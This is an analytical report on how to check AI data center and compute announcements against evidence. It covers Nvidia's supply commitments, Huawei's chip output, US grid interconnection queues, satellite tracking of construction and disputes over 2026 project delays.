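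In August 2026 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which covers roughly calendar 2027. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) reported that supply limited this figure and that customers' own forecasts implied a doubling. By December 1 Nvidia's forecast was about 75%, and Kress still saw demand exceeding supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). If customers' forecasts have not changed, customers want about 14% more than Nvidia expects to deliver.

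A shortage of 14% is much smaller than a reader of the headlines might expect, and it may not last. Matsuoka estimates that installed capacity under announced plans will grow about 2.6-fold by 2029. On Europe 2031's path, the world's AI compute would grow about 3.4-fold in the three years to the end of 2029, so chipmakers could supply everything announced so far with some left over. Companies will announce more before then, but a lack of chips is more likely to delay a 2027 project until 2028 than to stop it, and buyers without firm chip orders will probably wait longest.

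### Why production is better evidence than deals

Making more chips takes a much firmer commitment than signing a letter of intent. A manufacturer has to order equipment most of a year ahead, and the chip designer has to commit money for memory and wafers long before it sells a finished system. Known lead times also limit how wrong a near-term forecast can be, because a deal signed in December 2026 can't add much packaging capacity before the second half of 2027.

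Finished chips also appear in company accounts. An outside auditor examines Nvidia's annual accounts and its controls over financial reporting, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026). The quarterly figures that forecasters mostly use are unaudited. Even the annual audit covers revenue and inventory in dollars, not the number of chips, which analysts have to estimate.

The Decoder notes that Epoch AI bases its chip sales data on financial reports and analyst estimates because companies often don't disclose exact sales. Price changes can distort such estimates. Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, yet Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips will rise only 31% in 2026, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Dividing this year's revenue by last year's revenue per chip would overstate the number of chips by about 60%. Newer chips cost more because they do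 more, but some price increases add no computing power. One example is the 20% rise in packaging prices that TSMC was considering, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

Chips can also spend months in stock. Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026, up from $25.8 billion three months earlier. At a gross margin of 75%, the July inventory could become about $126 billion of sales, more than a quarter's revenue. The stock was a good sign because Nvidia was preparing to launch its Vera Rubin systems, which brought in $20 billion in the next quarter, as Shilov reported. Rising inventory without a new product would be more worrying.

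Chips may sit idle after delivery. *Counting Real AI Capacity* (Bajarin, 2026) counts fourteen stages between a chip order and billable compute, and finds that the hardest are now outside the chip itself. A campus can have its chips, transformers and substation and still earn nothing because nobody has filled the cooling system or the only crew qualified to test the racks is working elsewhere. Chip sales therefore give an upper limit on new compute, and how far the real figure falls below it depends on power and construction.

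A sale also doesn't prove that the customer has paid. Customers took an average of 60 days to pay Nvidia in the July quarter, up from 45 days the quarter before. Nvidia said it had given certain investment-grade customers longer to pay for large orders. At that quarter's rate of sales, the extra 15 days means customers owed Nvidia about $16 billion more, in effect a short-term loan. Revenue rose 18% that quarter, but Nvidia's operating cash flow fell from $50.3 billion to $24.1 billion, partly because of higher tax payments.

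Prepayments can be circular too, if a customer pays its deposit on chips with money from the supplier. Like other seller financing, such a deposit is better evidence that someone will make the chips than that demand for them will last.

### Nvidia's supply commitments as an early signal

Nvidia promises to buy memory, wafers and manufacturing capacity well before it sells the systems that use them. These supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The July figures include a schedule:

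| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate dates | Supply commitments due |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | August 2026 to January 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 and later | After January 2029 | $12 billion |

The $92 billion is far more than Nvidia needs for the products it sells in those six months, which would cost it about $58 billion at October's rate. Much of the rest must be for products it will sell in 2027 or later. The commitments due in the following two years show how much Nvidia expects to build one to two years ahead, when many of the sites in today's announcements should open.

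The signal worked well the last time a forecaster could have used it. In November 2025, Nvidia reported that its supply commitments had grown 63% in one quarter and its inventory 32%, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*. Nvidia forecast revenue of $65 billion for the next quarter, only 14% more than the $57 billion it had just reported. A year later, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the November 2025 figure. This is only one test, and it came during a boom in which most optimistic signals turned out to be right.

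The $390 billion of commitments could support roughly 33 to 45 GW. At a gross margin of 75%, each dollar of cost supports about four dollars of revenue, so the commitments could support $1.56 trillion of sales. Nvidia's revenue estimate for Ohio implies $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt of IT power. If the October commitments follow the July schedule, nearly all of this capacity would arrive by January 2029, at 15 to 20 GW a year, compared with the 12 to 17 GW needed for Nvidia's 2026 output. So although the commitments more than tripled in six months, they are consistent with fairly modest growth in gigawatts.

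Nvidia will probably add to its commitments, which would raise the estimate. But it said the July increase was mainly for memory, so higher memory prices probably explain part of it. Nvidia may also have signed contracts earlier than usual to secure scarce parts. Since it can cancel or reschedule some of its orders, a forecaster should watch for a fall in the total as closely as for a rise.

### China has the power but not the chips

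Checking only the electricity supply will catch many unrealistic announcements in most of the world, but it is almost useless in China. Energy is abundant there, but US export controls keep out the best foreign chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia got less than 1% of its data center revenue in the July quarter from Hopper chips for China, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data center computing products there.

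In a November 2026 Epoch AI report, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much computing equipment it could serve. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Blurred fan blades and water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that three of the buildings were running. The researchers then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming four months between sale and installation.

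They estimate that the campus was running 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's IT power in use at 170 MW. At that power, the site provides about 476,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, compared with 1.2 million for Nvidia's GB200. Epoch AI expects the next building to add 135 MW in early 2028 but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 274,000 per gigawatt. Using the GB200 figure to convert a Chinese announcement from gigawatts to H100-equivalents could therefore overstate its compute more than fourfold. Europe 2031 also finds a gap nationally, with China holding about 11% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100-equivalents.

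The buildings also appear to have room for more chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use because that is the reported rate for the surrounding Horinger New Area, though the rate for the Huawei campus itself may be different. A chip shortage would leave racks empty, but weak demand could also explain some of the empty racks.

Production figures give a much clearer picture. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Memory is the main limit:

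| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is easier to obtain |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's compute output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By then China should be making much more HBM, and each chip's weaker performance will become the bigger problem.

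Forecasters can use these numbers to test a Chinese plan even if they know little about the site. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that the AI lab DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data center it is building. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The chips would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much compute as Horinger has now. DeepSeek could get them within a year or so if Huawei gave it priority, but other Chinese buyers would have to wait. A gigawatt of chips like those now at Horinger would take more than half of Huawei's compute output for 2026, so Huawei could not fill several gigawatt-scale projects in China in the same year at near current production levels.

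## Checking announcements against power supply and grid connections

Chinese developers can get electricity but struggle to get chips, while a US developer with chips on order may wait years for a grid connection. Grid operators publish how much capacity is waiting to connect and how far the projects have progressed, which gives forecasters a check that doesn't depend on the companies' announcements. But the totals are greatly inflated. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 large users were asking to connect about 474 GW to the main Texas grid, roughly 90% of it for data centers. At a peak PUE of 1.3, those data centers could hold about 330 GW of IT equipment, three times the world's likely output of AI chips from 2026 to 2028.

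### From request to switch-on

A data center usually gets grid power in these steps, though the order varies between utilities:

1. The developer sends the local utility a request that gives the site, the maximum demand in megawatts and how quickly demand will rise.
2. The utility and the grid operator study the effect on the grid. They simulate whether lines would overload and work out what new equipment the site needs.
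3. The developer shows that it controls the land and posts a deposit or other financial security.
4. The developer and the utility sign an agreement on who pays for the new equipment and when power should be available.
5. The utility builds the lines and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage.
6. The grid operator gives its final approval and the utility switches on the connection, which the industry calls energizing. Demand then climbs over months or years.

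A project can drop out at any step. The list of projects going through the process is called an interconnection queue. One kind of queue is for power plants and batteries that would supply the grid, and the other is for large users that would draw from it. The two are easy to confuse because both can be huge. In June 2026, ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, had 463 GW in its queue for plants and batteries and 474 GW in its queue for large users. Only the plant queues have a long record of what happened to their projects.

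### What became of power plant requests

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, publishes an annual study of these queues. Its July 2026 edition covered requests from 2000 to 2020. The American Public Power Association reported that by the end of 2025, 13% of the requested capacity was operating and developers had withdrawn 75%. The rest was still in the queue.

The previous edition of *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) gives completion rates by capacity of 17% for gas plants, 15% for wind, 9% for solar and 5% for batteries. Texas had the highest regional rate, at 22%. Even of the capacity with signed agreements from 2000 to 2021, only 42% was operating by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 43%.

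The typical wait between a plant's grid connection request and commercial operation has also grown, from 22 months for plants that opened in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024. In 2025 it was more than five years in the regions with data.

Most proposed power plants drop out before signing a grid connection agreement. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, began one study cycle with 306 projects. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) shows that 216 remained in the second phase and 130 in the third.

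These rates are only a rough guide to data centers. The cost of a new transmission line can make a solar farm unprofitable, but a data center costing $30 billion per gigawatt can more easily absorb it, which suggests a higher completion rate for data centers. However, data center developers have also filed a large number of duplicate requests, which lower it.

### Large users waiting in Texas and PJM

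ERCOT's queue for large users held 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Seven months later it had more than doubled again. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown for April 2026, when the total was 445.8 GW:

| Stage | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
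| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's study requirements | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to switch on but not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

The last row slightly understates how much capacity has connected, because ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) counts each operating project at the most power it has drawn so far. A 1 GW campus that has reached only 300 MW counts as 300 MW.

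The 2% of capacity in the last two rows isn't a completion rate either, because most of the requests are new. A better comparison divides the 9.1 GW approved or operating in April 2026 by the 63 GW in the queue at the end of 2024, which gives about 14%. That is close to the completion rate for power plants, but many projects in the 2024 queue were never due to open by April 2026, and some of the 9.1 GW may have joined the queue after 2024.

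ERCOT is now studying large power users of at least 75 MW together, in a first group called Batch Zero. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first US grid operator to allocate capacity to large users this way. In late July about 205 GW was eligible, four times the power that all the world's AI chips will need at the end of 2026. Around 65 GW qualified as "base load", mainly projects whose earlier studies met ERCOT's criteria. Another 114 GW must compete for the remaining grid capacity, and ERCOT had not yet classified the other 25 GW. The competing projects will receive an allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032, which may be smaller than they requested. A forecaster should therefore doubt any 2027 opening date for one of these projects unless it has its own power supply.

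The projects closest to opening would use much less power in total. In August, 17 large users, mostly data centers, had passed every ERCOT check except the final approval to switch on, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Their combined demand would reach about 6.6 GW over roughly five years, an average increase of 1.3 GW a year.

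PJM has no single queue for large users, because local utilities handle the requests. The utilities tell PJM how much new demand they expect, and PJM uses this in its load forecast. Its 2025 forecast had peak demand growing by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30 GW of that growth. The forecast reflects some screening, so it can't be compared directly with ERCOT's raw total.

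Official forecasts can also include the same exaggerated requests. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reported that ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April put peak demand at 368 GW in 2032, compared with a record of 85.5 GW set in August 2023. Large users accounted for more than 250 GW of the forecast. Citing the forecast as independent support for the announcements would count many of the same projects twice.

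### Why the requests are so large

A developer that needs one site has good reason to apply for grid connections at several and build wherever it can get power first. If every developer applied at four sites and built at one, three-quarters of the projects in the queue would never be built, even though every developer intended to build. Energy Central's summary of the Latitude Media article calls these duplicates "phantom" loads and attributes many of them to hyperscalers shopping around. Other applicants are landowners or speculators who have no customer yet and hope to sell a site with a place in the queue.

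Applying has cost little compared with the value of a connection, and longer delays encourage companies to apply earlier and in more places. ABC13 reported that Texas had designed its old process for 40 to 50 projects. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026) counted 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

### What new rules do to a request

Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, set tougher conditions for large electricity users. Under the law, the utility AEP Texas asks for several things, including evidence of financial capability, construction money up front, proof of site control and disclosure of overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier. Batch Zero also requires financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT planned to ask a sample of developers for equipment orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the companies that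 would use the sites.

The security requirement will discourage speculators more than hyperscalers. For a 1 GW site it comes to $50 million, about 0.17% of the cost of the data center. Speculators may not have that much, but a hyperscaler could post it at five sites for $250 million, less than 1% of the cost of one campus. Paperwork has also kept projects out. By July, 47 projects totaling 20 GW had lost their chance of joining Batch Zero because they had not submitted a dynamic model, a computer simulation of how the site reacts to grid disturbances. ERCOT wants these models because large data centers can disconnect themselves when the voltage dips. It found that four groups of large users could together drop more than 3.2 GW at once.

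Requiring customers to pay for power they don't use is a stronger test. In 2025 AEP Ohio, a sister company of AEP Texas, introduced a tariff that makes new data centers pay for up to 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request. Data center requests to the utility fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW.

Federal policy has moved in the same direction. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider standard terms for users above 20 MW. The proposal included deposits, withdrawal penalties and faster studies for sites that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power.

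FERC had already tightened the rules for power plants. Developers now need larger deposits and control of 90% of a plant's land to apply to connect it to the grid. They then withdrew 733 GW of plant requests in 2025, and the national queue shrank to 1,971 GW, according to Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes*. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reported that withdrawals slowed to 245 GW in the first half of 2026. The new rules were probably only part of the reason for the withdrawals, since market conditions also changed.

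If ERCOT's total for large users falls sharply in 2027, much of the drop could come from duplicate requests leaving the queue rather than developers canceling real data centers. For the same reason, forecasters should give more weight to a gigawatt that enters the queue under the new rules than to one that entered in 2024.

But even contracts can add up to an implausible amount of demand. One utility, AEP Texas, had 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 that met the new state rules, 88% of them data centers. The 41 GW is nearly half of ERCOT's record peak demand. AEP says the timing depends on the availability of resources.

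### Opening before the grid is ready

Developers that generate their own power to avoid the wait for a grid connection mostly use natural gas, either in turbines and engines or in fuel cells, which convert the gas to electricity chemically, without burning it. Small units arrive sooner than large ones and let a campus open in stages. A site without a grid connection also needs spare units to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Batteries can cover short gaps in supply and smooth out sudden changes in demand, but they don't generate power.

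Another option is a flexible connection. The grid has spare capacity for most of the year, so a site can often connect sooner if it agrees to draw less power from the grid in the few hours when lines are full. During those hours, it can run on batteries or its own generators, or slow down its computing. ERCOT's new rules include an option of this kind, along with provisions for users that generate some or all of their own power.

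A fully off-grid site generally falls outside ERCOT's process, so its absence from the queue is weak evidence of whether it will open. It is more useful to know whether the site has an air permit, a gas supply and equipment on order.

Gas turbines and transformers are also scarce. In 2025 S&P Global reported waits of up to seven years for large gas turbines. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average delivery times that year at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. A developer that announces a 2028 campus but has ordered neither turbines nor transformers will probably be late. Energy Central reported that about 35% of the gas projects seeking support from a Texas state fund had withdrawn, with turbine shortages among the reasons.

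OpenAI's Ohio campus is planned to have 10 GW of on-site generation, more than the 6.3 GW of gas-fired capacity that developers planned to add across the US in 2026, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. In two weeks in the summer of 2026, the Texas grid operator ERCOT received requests to connect 14 GW of new generation, almost all of it gas, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026). At the historical 17% completion rate for gas, about 2.4 GW of that would be built.

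### Local and state opposition

On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data center connections until officials had checked the projects' use of power, water and public money. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) confirms that ERCOT paused energization for large data centers and cryptocurrency sites, including the 17 projects that needed only final approval. The research firm BNEF estimated that the delay could cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026).

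ERCOT issued conditional Batch Zero classifications on September 3, and state environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). ERCOT aimed to file its audit report by December 10. It had already said it would miss the April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study and had not set a new one.

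Local opposition is also strong. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, home to one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, voted to pause new applications. In November voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

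A local vote may only move a data center to another county, so it matters more for forecasting one site than for forecasting total compute. A statewide pause is more serious because it delays many projects at once. Forecasters will make their range too narrow if they treat Texas sites, or projects that share a guarantor, as independent.

### How to read a queue position

The power plant data give a starting probability that a project will be completed and show how much that probability rises at each stage. A project that withdraws can't open, so if 130 of 306 projects survive to the third phase of studies, the survivors' average chance of completion is about 2.4 times (306 ÷ 130) the whole group's chance at the start.

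| Stage reached | Chance of completion compared with a new request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1 (about 13%) | National plant data, by capacity |
| Second phase of studies | 1.4 times | One PJM cycle, by number of projects |
| Third phase of studies | 2.4 times | The same PJM cycle |
| Signed agreement | 3.2 times (about 42%) | National plant data, by capacity |
| Approved to switch on | No reliable figure | |

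Each multiplier applies to the original request, so a forecaster should use only the one for the latest stage. A 1 GW request then counts as 130 MW, and a signed agreement for 1 GW counts as 420 MW. The 42% is a little low because some of the plants with signed agreements were still under development. Among those that had either opened or withdrawn, 49% of the capacity had opened.

Estimates for large electricity users need some adjustment by judgment because nobody has published a long record for them. A data center request with no studies should start at a probability below 13%, particularly if the developer is looking at several sites. A request with a signed agreement, a minimum payment and a named tenant should start above 42%. Once a project is approved to switch on, most of the remaining doubt is about how quickly its demand will rise. The Texas pause shows that a government can still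 intervene before that approval.

The opening date needs a separate check. Plants that opened in 2024 took a median of 35 months to go from signing an agreement to commercial operation. At that pace, a site that signs in December 2026 and has no power of its own would open in November 2029.

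## Checking announcements against construction and installed hardware

Large data centers are easy to see in satellite images. Vantage's campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, covers 1,200 acres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and anyone who buys images can follow its construction from cleared land to finished roofs. Together with permits and company statements, these images help forecasters check how much of an announced campus has been built and how much of it is running. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers this way, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

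### From cooling fans to megawatts

The combination of cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings, and Epoch AI gets low-resolution images roughly every three days. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images that show details of 30 cm or less.

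Permits suggest what a developer will build next. Backup diesel generators usually need an air quality permit, and the application often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the size of each generator. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, but it increasingly falls short of it at the largest AI sites. Developers also change their plans after filing them.

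Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity in these steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling and count the units.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products gives the relationship.
3. Multiply by the number of units to get the site's total cooling capacity.
4. Divide by a "cooling overhead", which allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is IT power.
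5. Multiply IT power by the peak PUE to get facility power.
6. Convert IT power into chips. If nobody has disclosed the chips, assume the site holds the models its owner was buying one quarter earlier.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of the first three steps. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit, 144,480 gallons of water flow through the towers per minute. The industry usually assumes that every 3 gallons per minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, which gives a capacity of 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

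Most estimates are less exact. A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. When Epoch AI could check its estimates against another figure, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, though it had tuned the model partly on the same data. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 800 MW, the true value could easily be anywhere from 570 to 1,120 MW.

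Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work for them.

### Finished buildings and running chips

Satellite images show when a building looks finished, but the operator still has to install and test the equipment inside. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then. It had little other evidence for New Carlisle, Amazon's campus for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the last two buildings start running in October 2026, adding four months to the usual five for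 testing and unfinished cooling units.

This kind of inference went wrong at Abilene. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four of the eight buildings were probably running. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates the start of operations at the third and fourth buildings to late May. Even that may be too early, because Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a June press release from the developer, Crusoe, as evidence that neither was online yet.

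Heat is more direct evidence that chips are running. SynMax, which sells satellite-based construction data, also flies drones with thermal cameras. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a March 9 drone flight over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that the neocloud Nebius was supposed to have online by late 2025.

Company statements can also settle the question if they are specific enough. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. This is better evidence than Epoch AI's November figure of 824 MW, which assumes the last two buildings took as long to finish as earlier ones. Oracle gave no date for those two buildings.

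### The 2026 dispute over delays

In early 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate published a much-quoted estimate that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due that year would be late. Its sample covered 777 data centers worldwide that were larger than 50 MW and had been announced since 2024 (Sightline Climate press release, 2026). About 140 of these projects, totaling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW or so remained "in the announced stage with no signs of construction", according to the report as quoted in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

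If none of that 11 GW opened in 2026, 69% of the total would be late. Sightline's forecast that 30% to 50% would be late therefore implies that at least 3 GW would go from no visible construction to operation within the year, even though Sightline puts typical construction times at 12 to 18 months. For that to happen, developers would have to build unusually fast, or some of the projects would have to be further along than Sightline's data showed.

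Sightline had counted only nine canceled projects in its whole database. After Bloomberg used its US figures in April, other outlets made the story more alarming by reporting that half of US data centers faced delay or cancellation. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang said in Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers.

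The investment bank Jefferies found that 12 GW of the 24 GW of capacity due in the US in 2026 was under construction, according to a note reported by The Register. SynMax estimated that about 40% of US AI data center projects were at risk of delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. It found that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others were likely to be more than three months late.

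In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis replied with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). It argued that Sightline's list was probably skewed toward large, publicly announced projects from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to slip. It also said that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction for themselves in the US. SemiAnalysis's forecast for hyperscalers' self-built capacity in North America at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5%.

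| Study | Sample | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | World, over 50 MW, announced since 2024 | Capacity due in 2026 with construction under way | 5 of 16 GW |
| Jefferies | US | Capacity due in 2026 with construction under way | 12 of 24 GW |
| SynMax | US AI data center projects | Progress behind the company's or a tracker's date | About 40% of projects |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | North America, without low-probability projects | Change in SemiAnalysis's own forecast over six months | 1% to 5% |

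These figures measure different things. A project can lack visible construction without being late, and it can be late without being canceled. A forecast that hasn't changed can still be wrong. All three data firms sell their tracking to investors, so each has a commercial reason to argue that other sources are unreliable.

### Why the denominator matters

The share of planned data center capacity that gets built depends on which list is used as the baseline. If 10 GW of data centers opened in the US in 2026, that would be 83% of the 12 GW Sightline listed for the US, but only 42% of the 24 GW Jefferies listed.

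Some of the announcements on these lists were never realistic. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, though satellite images showed no progress. Another Texas project, Cloudburst, planned 1.2 GW but only 50 MW of it in 2026. Some public estimates counted the full 1.2 GW as due that year, so they would show 1.15 GW of delays even if the project stayed on schedule.

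Other studies support SemiAnalysis's claim that Sightline's data missed a lot of construction. Futurism (2026) reported that only a third of Sightline's 12 GW in the US, or about 4 GW, was under construction, while Jefferies counted 12 GW. Sightline also found that nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reported 8.5 GW in the US alone. Sightline's limits on size and announcement date explain part of the gap.

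But the reply doesn't show that serious projects open on time. It counts SemiAnalysis's forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 as a success, although as of June the forecast had only matched CoreWeave's own guidance. It also describes long delays at sites with real customers. Nebius's developer in New Jersey promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. Oracle told investors to expect its New Mexico campus for OpenAI in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis moved its estimate to 2029 because of problems with the gas pipeline.

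### How much opens on time

Goldman Sachs found that 72% of US data centers due to open within the following four quarters had opened on time. It expected this rate to fall, with about 60% of the capacity due in the next year and about 50% of the capacity due over the next two years opening on time.

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* checked 168 projects from a September 2025 database against what happened. The projects had 11 GW due by the end of June 2026, and half of that, 5.5 GW, opened on time.

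| Evidence | Time until the due date | Share on time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, past projects | Up to one year | 72% | Number of data centers |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast | Up to one year | 60% | Capacity |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast | Up to two years | 50% | Capacity |
| SynMax, past projects | Up to ten months | 50% | Capacity |

Rates based on capacity may be lower because big projects have less realistic schedules. For 12 of the 168 projects, the reported opening date was earlier than SynMax thought physically possible, and 11 of those were late. They averaged about 180 MW, almost three times the average for the whole list. The other, a 30 MW facility, opened on time.

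However, SynMax counted about 10 GW of total openings by June 2026, nearly as much as the 11 GW on the September list. Roughly half came from projects added to the database after September. Data centers usually take more than a year to build, so most of these later additions must already have been under construction when SynMax's partner compiled the list. A forecaster who cut the 11 GW in half would have been right about the listed projects but would have underestimated total openings by about half.

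The right rate therefore depends on the question. For a particular site due within a year, 50% to 70% is a reasonable starting point, which should move up or down with visible construction progress. Forecasts of total capacity also have to include projects that aren't on Sightline's list. Goldman Sachs discounted for delays and still expected 13.7 GW to open in the US in 2026, more than the total on Sightline's US list.

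Two long-range estimates circulated in late 2026, one that about 35% of announced US capacity will be built and the other that 199 GW of the 586 GW announced is real. They are probably the same estimate, since 199 is 34% of 586, so a forecaster should count them once. The share of projects that developers will eventually finish also doesn't indicate how many will open on time.

### A scorecard of dated promises

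Several of the best-known promises from 2025 had deadlines in 2026. The table compares them with what was operating at the end of November.

| Promise | Size and date | Evidence of what is operating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's first gigawatt for OpenAI | 1 GW in the second half of 2026 | Nothing under the original plan; about 0.4 GW of Nvidia chips added at Abilene since midyear, through Oracle (Epoch AI) | Companies replaced the plan |
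| AMD's and Broadcom's first gigawatts for OpenAI | 1 GW each, starting in the second half of 2026 | None at Abilene, which uses Nvidia chips (Epoch AI) | Open until December 31 |
| Anthropic's Google TPUs | Over 1 GW in 2026 | About 270,000 H100-equivalents expected at Lake Mariner by the end of October (Epoch AI) | Unresolved |
| Stargate at Abilene | Third and fourth buildings by March 2026; all eight by the third quarter | 618 MW of IT power in September (Oracle); an estimated 824 MW in November (Epoch AI) | Months late |
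| xAI's Colossus 2 | 1 GW within 12 months, or by February 2026 | 1,246 MW of IT power (Epoch AI) | About four months late, now above 1 GW |

The AMD and Broadcom promises are weaker than they sound because they only give a date for deployment to start, and installing a few racks on December 31 would technically meet it. AMD's warrant provides a useful check because OpenAI gets no AMD shares until it has deployed the first gigawatt. AMD would probably report the transfer to its shareholders, and until it does, forecasters should assume the first gigawatt isn't finished.

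Anthropic's TPUs are difficult to count from outside. Anthropic shares Lake Mariner, the visible part of the buildout, with G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. Investors financing more than 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic expected to pay out only about 70% of the money by summer 2027, so the order will not be complete in 2026. Anthropic may also be using many TPUs in Google's own data centers, but outsiders often can't tell which customer uses a cloud company's chips.

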